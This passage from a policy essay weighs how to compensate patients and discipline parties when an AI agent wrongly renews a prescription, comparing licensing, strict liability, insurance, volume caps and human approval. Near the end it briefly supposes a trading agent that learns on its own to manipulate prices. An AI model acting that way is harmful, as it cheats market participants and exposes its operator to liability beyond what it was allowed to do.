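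It is also unclear what the board would revoke. According to Harvard's health law center, CHLPI, the proposal would give developers a license for the base model. Dozens of products may run on one base model, and revoking its license would stop all of them, even if the dangerous renewal came from one company's badly written instructions. If each product had its own license instead, a company could change a few lines, rename the product and apply again.

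A board would therefore need smaller sanctions. Bressman and colleagues would let the board put a system on probation or order a patch, and hospitals could switch off a single function. In the blood-thinner case, the board could suspend only renewals of blood thinners until the developer had fixed the error and passed a new test, and the developer would lose money each day of the suspension.

### Insurance, caps and human approval

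A state could also keep the basic rules and add safeguards, such as requiring insurance, limiting how much work one licensee may supervise, or requiring a person to approve irreversible acts.

Ordinary liability insurance pays only what the insured person legally owes, so an injured patient may get nothing if the clinic and the provider were both careful. Under a 2018 UK law, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule for prescriptions could be cheap. If one in every 50,000 renewals caused a $100,000 injury, negligence law might leave the patients with the loss, but compensating them would cost about $2 per renewal, plus the insurer's expenses.

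The Cicero Institute's bill suggests insurance coverage similar to a human specialist's, such as $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. But a faulty software update could injure 30 patients in an afternoon, which one doctor would rarely do in a year, and 30 claims of $100,000 would use up the whole policy. Coverage should therefore grow with the number of patients. The bill also requires insurance for late claims to last a year past the state's deadline for malpractice suits, but it requires companies to keep records of each software version for only two years. If the deadline is longer than two years, a patient could file an insured claim after the company has deleted records that could have served as evidence.

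Texas already caps how many people a physician can delegate prescribing to, and the FAA has proposed a cap of 100 aircraft for drone delivery companies with a basic permit. A state could similarly cap AI prescription renewals at 2,000 a month under each physician's name. A service with 10,000 renewals a month would then need five physicians, each of whom could lose their license. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, and it would make a safe system as expensive as a dangerous one. A regulator could deal with that by raising the cap as the system's record improved.

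Human approval is the most familiar safeguard. According to Tanner, every Doctronic prescription renewal still needed a licensed practitioner's authorization in early November 2026. Approval takes time and reviewers miss errors, so it works better for a small number of serious acts than for everything. Whether an act can be reversed also depends on timing. A clinic can cancel a renewal until the patient takes the tablets, so a short delay on risky drugs might prevent as many injuries as a hurried approval.

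### Who answers for the blood thinner

| Approach | Who pays the patient | Who can lose a license or permission | Who has most reason to prevent the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer-style liability | The clinic | The physician, under existing rules | The clinic |
| Strict product liability | The provider, if the agent was defective | The physician, under existing rules | The provider |
| Licensed operator | The company that holds the license, if care fell below a human provider's standard | That company | That company |
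| Licensed AI system | The clinic and physician if the task was supervised, the developer if it was autonomous | The system, at its developer's expense | The developer, and the clinic when it supervises |
| Insurance, caps and approval | An insurer, if someone is liable or the law makes the insurer pay first | The physician who approved the renewal or exceeded the cap | The insurer, through its prices, and the approving physician |

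The table assumes that the clinic and the provider are different companies. In a service like Doctronic's, one company builds the agent and treats the patient, so it would mostly be the defendant under all of the first three approaches. When the clinic and provider are separate, the patient is better off if he can recover everything from the clinic, which can seek a share from the provider. The clinic can then choose agents partly by how much of the loss their providers agree to bear.

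Separate rules can handle compensation and discipline. For prescribing, the most convincing combination is an operator's license with strict liability and insurance that pays the patient first. The regulator could stop the dangerous renewals without closing the whole service, and the patient wouldn't have to prove which company made the mistake. The physician would answer for her own actions, such as approving a protocol that ignored signs of bleeding.

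The same system would be far too burdensome for an agent that buys printers, because a refund solves most problems with those purchases. It also wouldn't establish the guilty mind that some offenses require. A regulator could still suspend a trading agent that had learned on its own to manipulate prices, and make its operator repay the profits, without deciding whether anyone had committed a crime.
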